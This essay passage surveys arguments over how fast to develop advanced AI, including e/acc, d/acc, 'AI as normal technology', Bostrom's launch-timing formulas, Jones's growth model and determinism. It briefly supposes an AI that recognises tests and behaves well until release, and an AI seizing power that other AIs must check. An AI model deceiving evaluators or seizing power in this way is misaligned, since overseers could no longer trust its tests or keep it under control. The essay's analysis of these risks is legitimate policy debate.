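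The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 tested Wildavsky's confidence almost at once. Four days after the reactor began to melt, Wildavsky (1979) asked in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, whether the accident refuted his claim that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. He thought not, because accidents show that risk is part of life. Later events largely supported his view. The operators of America's other reactors soon set up a shared inspectorate, knowing that one more accident could close them all. But the plant also had a thick containment building, which kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Engineers had included it in case of an accident that had never happened before, and the industry could learn from its error because of that foresight.

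### Thierer and permission

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, turned the argument into a rule for governments in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that these will do serious harm. He thought courts, competition and existing consumer law could deal with most problems as they appear.

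His main evidence is the internet. In the 1990s the United States let anyone start a website without a licence, and American companies came to dominate the industry. This is good evidence that freedom to experiment produces a lot of innovation, but weaker evidence that societies then correct the mistakes. A 1996 law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, so Congress largely kept the courts from correcting social media's mistakes, though lawsuits are one of the ways a decentralised society is supposed to learn.

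### Errors that nobody recovers from

These writers all allow exceptions. Thierer would accept advance restrictions where harm is highly probable, irreversible and catastrophic, but as with More's proactionary principle, evidence of such harm may come too late. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine a situation in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. They write that a society in that position would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. They were describing a society that had lost confidence in its institutions or felt under threat, and Wildavsky often suspected that fear of technology came more from people's minds than from the technology. He might have said the same about AI, but that would be a claim about how dangerous AI is, and the argument was meant to work without one.

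The hospital example changes completely for such errors. Suppose that 20 laboratories each run an experiment with a 1% chance of killing everyone, including the staff of the other 19. The chance of disaster is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%,

and one laboratory working alone would be much safer. Variety protects a society only when harm stays near the people who cause it. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future technology will make devastation the default unless societies change how they govern themselves.

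### Effective accelerationism

Three groups have applied these ideas to AI. They all distrust central control but agree on little else. The most enthusiastic is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who later founded a chip company, started with a few others in 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In the founding texts, they argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up, and that life, markets and machine intelligence all continue this tendency. They see capitalism as a search for the arrangements that do this best, so they think anyone who restrains it is working against the natural tendency of the universe.

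Using up energy efficiently is a strange basis for a policy, because wildfires do this too and nobody feels obliged to help them spread. The founders of e/acc also say they have no particular loyalty to biological life. They might therefore count a society in which machines replaced people as a success, whereas Cowen's readers presumably want to survive the transition themselves.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, gave the movement a more ordinary economic argument in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He cites Hayek to argue that central planners never know enough, and says that markets prevent monopolies and cartels. A month later OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Fortune (2023), Andreessen saw the firing as a fight between accelerationists and doomers, and posted "E/acc!"

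### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, replied to Andreessen in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to choose which technologies come first. He proposes speeding up those that help people protect themselves and that spread power, an approach called defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that defence and decentralisation belong together. Small communities can govern themselves where defence is easy, but where attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules or hand power to a protector who never gives it back. As an example, he imagines a pandemic in 2042, when air filters already slow the virus, cheap testers detect it in a single breath, and laboratories everywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. When 60% of people wear a mask or stay at home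 after a positive test, each case leads to fewer than one new case, and the outbreak dies out without anyone ordering a lockdown.

Critics told Buterin that this would be a fine plan if the world had fifty years, but that superintelligence might be six years away. He first proposed legal liability, especially for people who use AI, because they would then demand tools that stay under their control. He also suggested making companies liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give every owner of a data centre a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would support creating the capability for a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

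*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that defensive acceleration works only if its followers keep building the right things and praising others who do, and that incentives tend to weaken these habits over generations. It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive, because a model that designs vaccines might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience without calling for faster AI development. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the world. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they rebuilt their factories around the motors. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. If adoption is that slow, organisations can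 test each use of AI before trusting it with anything important.

They want to place defences where attacks arrive. A model has no way to distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, so email filters and secure browsers protect people better than a model that refuses. They also oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few trusted companies. When everyone depends on the same system, a flaw in it exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

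*AI is not normal technology* objects that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions. That is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly allow for it. They admit that some of the policies they favour, including openly released models and competing regulators, would make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend these policies, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course. Changing course would be difficult with openly released models, because a government could change the rules on future releases but couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.

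*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, defends this position against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. It separates two arguments that readers had run together. Slow adoption is a reason to expect jobs to change slowly, but it doesn't protect against criminals, who can do harm with AI without first reorganising a company. Safety from misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

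Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is computer security. Programs that search for software flaws at superhuman scale have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them because they have deeper access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor also recall the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and they expect AI to expose schools, hospitals and power grids similarly. They also say the American government's record on resilience is underwhelming, because resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, and Washington is bad at all of that. This is a large concession, because Cowen writes as though the society that can take the plunge already exists, while the argument's most careful defenders think governments still have to build it.

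### Whether the market picks the right direction

Unlike Andreessen, Buterin doesn't trust the market to choose which technologies people should build. Clean indoor air, for example, would prevent a great deal of disease, but a building owner who pays for it can't charge everyone who avoids the flu as a result. Investors therefore put less money into such technologies than their value to society justifies, and more into whatever customers will pay for.

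Narayanan and Kapoor give a more useful answer because they compare industries. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. More careful companies did better commercially, partly because regulators could revoke licences. Social media companies competed to make their feeds more compelling and had little reason to study the harm. They argue that the industries differ because everyone can see who caused a car crash, while researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms do to people.

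AI will produce both harms that are noticed quickly and harms that may go unnoticed. A company whose software deletes a customer's files will hear about it within hours, but a model that slightly distorts the judgement of millions of people may never prompt a lawsuit. *Radical Optionality* grants some truth to the idea that competition rewards responsible development. The idea holds wherever buyers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, but they can't do so if a model behaves well in tests and badly months later.

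Many defenders of decentralisation would reply that governments are even worse judges. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, complains that people worried about AI are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce a risk that is far from certain. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle is attractive, but it also applies to the belief that superintelligence will be safe. That belief is controversial too, and a company that acts on it imposes the risk on people who reasonably reject it.

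### Many AIs watching one another

Some defenders of decentralisation think AIs will keep each other in check. Suppose a thousand systems of similar strength work for different owners. If one tries to seize power, the owners of the other 999 will want to stop it, and their systems can notice what it is doing faster than any human could. In a 2023 essay for *Wired*, the science-fiction writer David Brin compared this to lawsuits, in which a person facing a clever and hostile lawyer hires another clever lawyer.

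The argument holds only if the AIs are about equally strong and fail in different ways. Developers train most of them by similar methods on much the same text, so a fault in one may well exist in the others. The AIs must also have more to gain from checking one another than from cooperating. Even real rivalry may do little to protect a much weaker third party. In the nineteenth century, the European empires constantly checked one another and still colonised weaker peoples.

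Buterin would like the argument to be true but doubts that it is. Ethereum's community had to work hard to stop any one program from running most of its network. It cut the leading program's share from over 70% to under 45%, which the market would not have done on its own. According to the crypto news site Unchained, he also objects that many markets are natural monopolies, so leaving AI to the free market could end with one company controlling it. With superintelligence, the strongest system might improve itself so quickly that nothing could restore the balance. Even if the balance held, he worries that humans would live as pets.

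### A few companies at the frontier

The best objection to applying this tradition to AI is probably that a handful of companies train the most capable models. OpenAI began as an attempt to prevent such concentration. Fortune explains that after Google bought the laboratory DeepMind for $600 million, OpenAI's founders feared Google's lead would grow into a monopoly. But by late 2023, when ForkLog reported Buterin's worries about centralisation, OpenAI had become another centre of power over AI, with about 500 employees and more than 100 million users.

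Hayek placed planning by organised industries, "in other words, monopoly", between central planning and competition, and said that few people like this halfway house when they see it. Frontier AI development partly resembles it, although the companies compete, often fiercely, and so aren't a monopoly. When one of them decides to train a much stronger model, very few people hold the relevant knowledge, and most of those who would bear the consequences aren't customers who could take their money elsewhere.

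Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the methods for building capable AI are widely known, and they estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those anyone can download. Buterin points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained a leading model for about $6 million, although that figure covers only the final training run. On this evidence, no company can keep its lead for long.

A gap of a few months is small enough to leave customers a choice. It is less reassuring about safety, because the followers can't check what the leader's newest model does while only the leader has it. If AI speeds up its own development, a few months could also mean a much larger difference in capability.

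The amount of decentralisation therefore depends on the decision. Millions of people decide how to use AI, and their mistakes mostly stay local, much as Hayek and Wildavsky would expect. But only a few executives decide what to train next, and a fault in their models reaches all of those users at once. Cowen's line is convincing about how people use AI, but applied to training it means that a few companies accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

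Society could spread that second decision more widely by encouraging open models, which would let more people look for faults and end the dependence on a few suppliers. But open models would also let many more people cause a disaster, the danger in the example of the 20 laboratories. In 2026 Buterin still objected to building AGI as undifferentiated acceleration, and promoted tools that let people use AI privately and use it to check software.

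Under his design for a soft pause, industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies all signed a weekly approval, while ordinary laptops would need no permission. The bodies would have to approve every company's chips or none, so they couldn't favour one company over another. But any one of them could shut down nearly all the world's large-scale AI by withholding its signature, which is a surprising amount of power for an advocate of decentralisation to give a single body.

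## The argument that delay costs more lives than it saves

Slowing AI down would also delay any medicine it might produce. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other illnesses. If superintelligence could cure those illnesses, a year's delay would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in a series of models and concludes that people alive today should often accept a high risk of catastrophe to get the technology soon. The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is known mainly for warning about human extinction.

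Bostrom judges the choice only by what it does to people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who may never be born. He also treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, though he expects it to be more gradual.

### Surgery, not Russian roulette

Bostrom rejects the comparison critics often make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A healthy person who refuses to play roulette goes on living, he argues, whereas everyone alive today is going to die even if nobody builds superintelligence. He gives the same answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who say that everyone dies if anyone builds it.

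He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk of death, but success would bring many healthy years. Whether to operate, and when, depends on how fast the disease is progressing, how good life would be afterwards and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

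The simplest version of the model compares launching now with never launching. People have an average of about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and someone who kept that risk for life would live another 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone at that level, and *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

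(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means *x* below about 97%. If people would have only 60 years left after a successful launch, the bar falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ · *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is that chance after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. With a constant yearly risk *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years give *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If life became twice as good but life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the bar would be 67%.

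Bostrom repeated the longevity estimate in November 2026 on The a16z Show, the podcast of Marc Andreessen's investment firm. According to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*, he put life expectancy at 1,200 to 1,400 years and said this was "maybe" a "quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK adds that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long.

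The exact figure matters little. With 140 years instead of 1,400, the bar is still 71%. If a safe superintelligence had only a 5% chance of curing ageing and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the average life after launch would be 108 years and the bar would be 63%. Hardly anyone would accept a 63% risk of death for a 5% chance of a cure, even one that added many centuries of life. The bet passes because the formula counts every year equally, so a small chance of a vastly longer life outweighs an ordinary one.

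The model also gives a failed launch a value of zero, as if the worst AI could do was kill everyone instantly. Bostrom points out that some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence, which would make a higher chance of misalignment acceptable. But some failures could be worse than death, such as a permanent tyranny whose subjects can't escape or die. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97% to about 49%.

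### How long to wait for a better surgeon

Few people who want to slow AI development are asking to prevent superintelligence forever, so the more useful question is when to launch it. If safety research reduces the risk *p* at a steady rate *k* a year, the risk falls from *p*₀ to *p*₀e^(−*kt*) after *t* years.

Consider waiting one more year. During that year a share *m*₀ of people die, and each loses a chance 1 − *p* of a life lasting 1/*m*₁ years. Meanwhile the risk falls by about *kp*, which gives everyone else a better chance of that long life. They also live through the year of waiting, which is worth one year. Measured in units of the long life, the cost and the benefit of waiting are equal when

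*m*₀(1 − *p*) = *kp* + *m*₁.

Solving for *p* gives the level of risk at which to launch:

*p** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*k* + *m*₀).

Bostrom's appendix reaches the same rule by finding the launch date that maximises expected years of life. The best delay is the time it takes for the risk to fall to *p**, or

*t** = (1/*k*) × ln(*p*₀ ÷ *p**).

If the risk is already below *p**, the best delay is zero.

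If the starting risk is 50% and *k* is 0.01, the risk falls by about 1% of its value each year and *p** is 69%. The risk is already below that level, so society should launch at once. With the same starting risk and a *k* of 0.1, *p** is 19% and the best delay is about 9.5 years. If *k* is 0.5, research removes 39% of the remaining risk each year. *p** is then under 5%, but the risk falls to that level in about 4.8 years.

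So both slow and fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, people die waiting for small improvements, and when it is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest optimal delay is about 9.6 years, when *k* is near 0.08. With a starting risk of 10%, the optimal delay is zero at *k* = 0.1 and about a year and a half at *k* = 0.5.

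When *k* is 0.01, launching at once means accepting a coin toss on everyone's life because research isn't helping. People who think alignment is very hard usually take slow progress as a reason not to launch. The model favours launching because it treats not launching as nearly as bad as a failed launch. A person has 40 years of life left without a launch and zero after a failed one, which is a small difference when a successful launch is worth 1,400 years.

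### What changes the answer

Bostrom then relaxes the assumption that all years count equally. He applies a discount rate of 3% a year, makes life after launch twice as good, and finally lets extra years lose some of their value as lives get longer. For a starting risk of 50%, his formulas give these delays:

| Assumptions | *k* = 0.01 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | none | 9.5 years | 4.8 years |
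| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 29 years | 11.6 years | 4.9 years |
| Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting, better life, and extra years worth less | about 4 years | about 8.5 years | about 4.4 years |

Discounting future years favours delay because most of the benefit of launching advanced AI would come centuries later, while the risk of losing one's present life is immediate. A better life after launch favours speed, although the effect levels off. Once the benefit is very large, increasing it further hardly changes the best time to launch, because the aim is already to maximise the chance of getting it. If life after launch would be much better than life now, discounting can start to favour speed, since impatient people want the improvement soon.

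The last row accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lifespan. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this reluctance with a standard formula from health economics, in which ten extra years matter more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390.

Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are mostly modest holds up well when safety progress is moderate or fast. When progress is slow, the best delay changes from none to 29 years and back to none as reasonable assumptions change. The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is even more sensitive to assumptions. With a 3% discount rate and no improvement in quality of life, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If safe superintelligence has only a 5% chance of curing ageing, the acceptable risk falls from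 63% to about 4%.

The argument depends heavily on whether people should care as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about next year. Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a benefit merely because it comes later. But in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's concern for their future may reasonably weaken as their psychological links to it weaken. Somebody aged 1,300 might share almost no memories, friends or ambitions with the person who took the gamble at 40. People who accept Parfit's argument can want a much longer life and still refuse to trade most of their present one for it.

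### How fast people are actually dying

Bostrom's timing model overstates how many people will die in the near term. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 years left to live. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. The average is right, but most of those deaths lie decades ahead, when people now young or middle-aged grow old.

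The case for haste depends on how many people die during the wait. If *k* = 0.1, lowering the death rate from 2.5% to 0.76% reduces the level of risk at which to launch from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay rises from 9.5 years to about 21. The lower death rate overcorrects, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. A fuller calculation would give results between these two sets of figures.

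The difference is larger still for the young. A healthy 20-year-old already has the yearly risk of death that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so launching this year would bring them no immediate gain in safety. They could wait a long time for the risk from AI to fall before ageing became a serious danger. An 80-year-old, by contrast, has perhaps nine years left. With *k* = 0.1, the model gives an acceptable risk of 52% for that life expectancy, so that person would take the 50% gamble immediately.

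Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ in this way. He thinks the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Many governments and ethicists give extra weight to helping people who are badly off, and he argues that doing so here makes the best delay even shorter. He also thinks poverty strengthens the case for speed, because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average even though their populations are younger.

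That last step assumes that poor people would get the treatments soon after they existed. Effective drug combinations for HIV cut deaths in rich countries from 1996, but most African patients did not get them until the mid-2000s or later. If a cure for ageing spread as slowly, launching advanced AI earlier would expose poor people to the full risk immediately but bring them the benefit years later.

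Someone could also hold that about 70 years is a full life, and that dying after that is no great misfortune. This view would favour the young and therefore support delay. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that people undervalue late years because old age now brings pain, loneliness and decline. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to keep living. But the study concerns months, and people who value another month may still not want another thousand years.

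### Moving fast, then pausing

In the model so far, society can launch AGI at any time. In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build AGI from any deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly, run it under restrictions and use it in their own research. He therefore expects very fast safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that.

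The launch rule shows why this favours a short pause. If researchers could halve the risk every three months, it would be worth waiting as long as the risk was above about 1%. Once progress slowed to *k* = 0.1, that threshold would rise to 19%, and it would be better to launch any system with a lower risk. Bostrom sums up his strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and in many he would also speed up the work before AGI to reach the productive period sooner.

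His pause can also depend on test results. In one version, the new system's risk is unknown, and the decision-maker gives equal weight to seven possible levels between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. A system with an 80% risk fails a test 80% of the time. Ignoring safety progress in the meantime, a single pass would reduce the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%. The decision-maker launches early after repeated passes and waits longer after repeated failures, which is better than fixing a date in advance.

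Tests in this model are unusually effective because a dangerous system usually reveals itself. If a system could recognise a test and behave well until release, passing would be much weaker evidence of safety. The whole recommendation also depends on someone being able to pause at the end. If competition forces an immediate launch instead, society will have reached the most dangerous point sooner without the pause that justified speeding up. Bostrom warns that pauses can go badly wrong, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

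### Growth instead of survival

Economists have studied a similar choice, measuring gains in consumption rather than lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines an AI that each year raises consumption at a rate *g* and has a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society uses it for some time, then switches it off and keeps the gains.

Let *u*(*c*) be the value of a year of life at consumption *c*, and *u*′(*c*) the value of one more unit of consumption. Another year of AI adds *gc* to consumption, which is worth *gc* × *u*′(*c*). It also brings a chance *δ* of losing *u*(*c*). Society should stop when these are equal, which means when

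*u*(*c*) ÷ (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* ÷ *δ*.

The left side is the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. In his baseline case, AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so the right side is 10. Since 6 is less than 10, society should start.

As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money, so the left side rises. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income is worth the same, it rises by 1 each time consumption grows about 2.7 times. Getting from 6 to 10 takes four such steps, or 40 years of AI. Consumption is then 55 times higher, and the chance of having survived is e^(−0.4), or 67%, which means society has accepted a one in three chance of extinction.

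A modest change in the assumptions overturns this. Economists often assume that extra income loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. With a standard curvature of 2 instead of 1, society stops the AI after about four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher, having accepted a total risk of only about 4%. With this curvature, even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most 14%, because money eventually stops making life much better. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5 and society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature.

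Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. Suppose people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1% a year. Halving their mortality makes their remaining lives worth a third more, so they should accept up to a 25% risk even if AI makes them no richer. Jones finds that medical benefits greatly increase the acceptable risk, which brings him much closer to Bostrom. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI would mainly make people richer or mainly extend their lives.

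The two models also imply opposite sequences. Jones would use AI for a while and then stop, because in his model the danger continues for as long as the AI runs. Bostrom would wait and then launch, because in his model the danger occurs once, at launch, and earlier research can reduce it. If advanced AI is dangerous both when it arrives and every year afterwards, each model omits one of these dangers.

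Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They compare outcomes ranging from human extinction to an economy of abundance, and ask what a typical person would choose. They find that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies very large spending on AI safety, far more than the world spends now, and that in some cases a typical person would prefer that nobody build the technology.

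By Jones's numbers, someone with logarithmic utility who values a year of life at six times their annual consumption would permanently give up about 6% of their consumption to remove a one-off 1% risk of extinction, and 45% to remove a 10% risk. This is true even if they don't care about future generations, so a person-affecting view doesn't automatically favour speed.

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can make humanity safer in the long run. If every year at a dangerous stage of technology carries some risk, passing through that stage faster lowers the total risk. At 0.2% a year, for example, a stage lasting 50 years would carry a total risk of about 10%, and one lasting 25 years about 5%. Richer societies are also willing to spend more on safety, so growth brings proper safeguards sooner.

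This is probably the best argument for general economic growth as a safety measure, but it applies poorly to AI. Aschenbrenner and Trammell discuss accelerating the whole economy, where safety improves along with everything else. Accelerating AI alone could bring forward the danger but not the wealth or institutions for dealing with it. And if the risk comes from the step itself, as it does when someone switches on a new kind of mind, taking that step sooner doesn't reduce the risk.

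### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom once gave the classic argument for patience. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that an advanced civilisation could support a huge number of happy people across the nearby galaxies, so each year of delay prevents a vast number of good lives. Extinction would lose that whole future, while a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of it, because galaxies last for billions of years. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of even one billion years is 10 million.

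The impersonal view doesn't imply waiting forever, because something else may destroy civilisation first. Let *b* be the background risk of existential catastrophe each year. Maximising the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch gives

*p** = *b* ÷ (*k* + *b*),

which is almost the same rule as before, with the yearly chance that humanity dies in place of the yearly chance that a person does. If *b* is 0.1% and *k* is 0.1, society should wait until the risk is about 1%, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50%. If *b* is 1%, it should launch at 9%, after 17 years. People who take the two views can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is, and how fast research is reducing that danger, and still want launch dates decades apart.

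Person-affecting views have serious defenders. A couple who decide not to have a child don't seem to wrong anybody, and it is odd to say they have deprived someone of a life. If creating happy people doesn't benefit those people, the trillions who might live in other galaxies are no reason to let people who are already alive die.

But the strict version has consequences that few people accept. It permits a plan that gives everyone alive today a slightly longer and happier life and then leaves the world empty. It also ignores children born before the launch. About 130 million babies are born every year, so if the launch were ten years away, today's calculation would leave out more than a billion people who would be alive by then.

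Replying to critics after he published the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He suggested it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", where rival theories each get some say in a decision. He added that governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, so the impersonal view is even further from how they make decisions than the person-affecting view is.

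He is right that politicians mostly serve the living. But they also make rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries, and many voters would be appalled by human extinction for reasons other than their own deaths. A parliament of moral theories also probably wouldn't adopt one faction's timetable unchanged. If the person-affecting members want a 10-year delay and the impersonal members want 39, they might agree on a length in between, or on spending heavily to raise *k*, which both sides should welcome.

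### What people want, and who agreed to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse. If anyone objects that an early launch is reckless, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. But people will repeat the striking phrases about surgery and 170,000 deaths a day without the qualifications. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for which question he answers first, especially if a catastrophe might prevent him from answering the second.

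Philosophers routinely explore views they don't hold, and they would learn less if they stopped. The paper also states in its title that it is about existing people, and it repeats this restriction in its conclusion, in the same paragraph as the surgery analogy. But Häggström has a point about how people may quote it, because the sentence that calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence omits the restriction.

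Häggström's objection about preferences is harder to answer, because it applies even if only existing people count. People care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want humanity to continue, want their grandchildren to grow up, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom considers concern for other living people and thinks it roughly cancels out: the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want to hurry for their grandparents'. That doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue after everyone now alive has died. Häggström, who is 58 and would gain from an early cure for ageing, cares about future generations, but Bostrom's model has no term for this. He suspects that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life.

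Bostrom could reply that people have never had to think seriously about the offer, and that their answers might change if a cure were close. Häggström anticipates this reply and calls it paternalism. He says that overruling people for their own good is sometimes justified, but not when it carries a large chance of killing them.

The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk, including those who object. Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring it from a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent at all.

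A supporter of acceleration can answer that a ten-year pause would also decide the fate of hundreds of millions of people without their permission, including sick people who never agreed to wait. This shows that consent can't be the only consideration, but the two cases differ somewhat. Most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger than to fail to rescue them from an old one, which is why doctors may not test a promising drug on patients without asking, even when people die because of the delay. If that distinction is sound, comparing the expected years of life on each side leaves out an important moral difference.

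### Curing ageing another way

The argument also depends on superintelligence being the only realistic way to live much longer. Ordinary medicine or narrower AI might slow ageing sooner, which would remove much of the reason to hurry. In the simple model with *k* = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, the best delay would rise from 9.5 years to about 25 if people could expect to live another 200 years without superintelligence.

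Bostrom considers this possibility. He says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. A 50-year wait would then lose about as many lives as a wait of less than ten years does now. He also models mortality that falls sharply just before launch, and finds that the best pauses get longer, though not dramatically unless people discount the future only a little. But he treats falling mortality as a variation on the main case and never estimates how likely it is. He expects medical advances to spread slowly because they must go through clinical trials, and thinks systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them.

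Progress against ageing has been slow, but the clinical trials that hold it back would also delay cures designed by a superintelligence, unless governments agreed to relax them. If they did, promising treatments from human researchers and specialised AI could be developed faster too. Each treatment that worked would lower *m*₀, and therefore the risk that people today should be willing to accept.

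## The argument that advanced AI will be built whatever anyone decides

Bostrom and Jones both ask when society should switch on advanced AI, which assumes that society gets to choose. Technological determinists doubt that it does. They think human choices don't significantly change how technology develops, so society would have little control over when superintelligence arrives.

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean any of four things:

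1. Somebody will build it eventually.
2. Nobody can change when it arrives.
3. Nobody can change what form it takes, such as whether it replaces workers or assists them.
4. Anyone who could help build it may as well do so.

Even if advanced AI will eventually be built whatever anyone decides, people's decisions could still affect when and how it is built, and those who built it would still be responsible for doing so. Similarly, everybody dies eventually, but doctors can often change when and how, and courts don't accept the inevitability of death as a defence to murder.

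Each claim also needs its own evidence. A determinist who says that somebody will eventually build advanced AI has to show that no barrier could last everywhere for a very long time. The claim that the timing is fixed is stronger, because it requires that whenever one group holds back, another promptly does the same work. The form is fixed only if one design works much better than the rest, or if competition eliminates the alternatives. Whether to help is a moral question that historical facts alone cannot settle.

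### The case for inevitability

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the argument its classic form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected people to be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government was terrified of the danger, because each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that laws against such advances would only ensure that somebody else made them first. Blocking AI might not prevent superhuman intelligence, since Vinge thought it could also come from computer networks, closer links between people and machines, or improvements to the human brain.

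He thought people could still influence the form the technology took, though. He compared it to an avalanche, whose course depends partly on how people set it off, and he wanted more work on tools that make humans cleverer. But he also expected strict safety rules to make AI less capable and competition to favour AI without them, which leaves people with less choice than the avalanche comparison suggests.

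Three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, make the most detailed recent case in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at the company.

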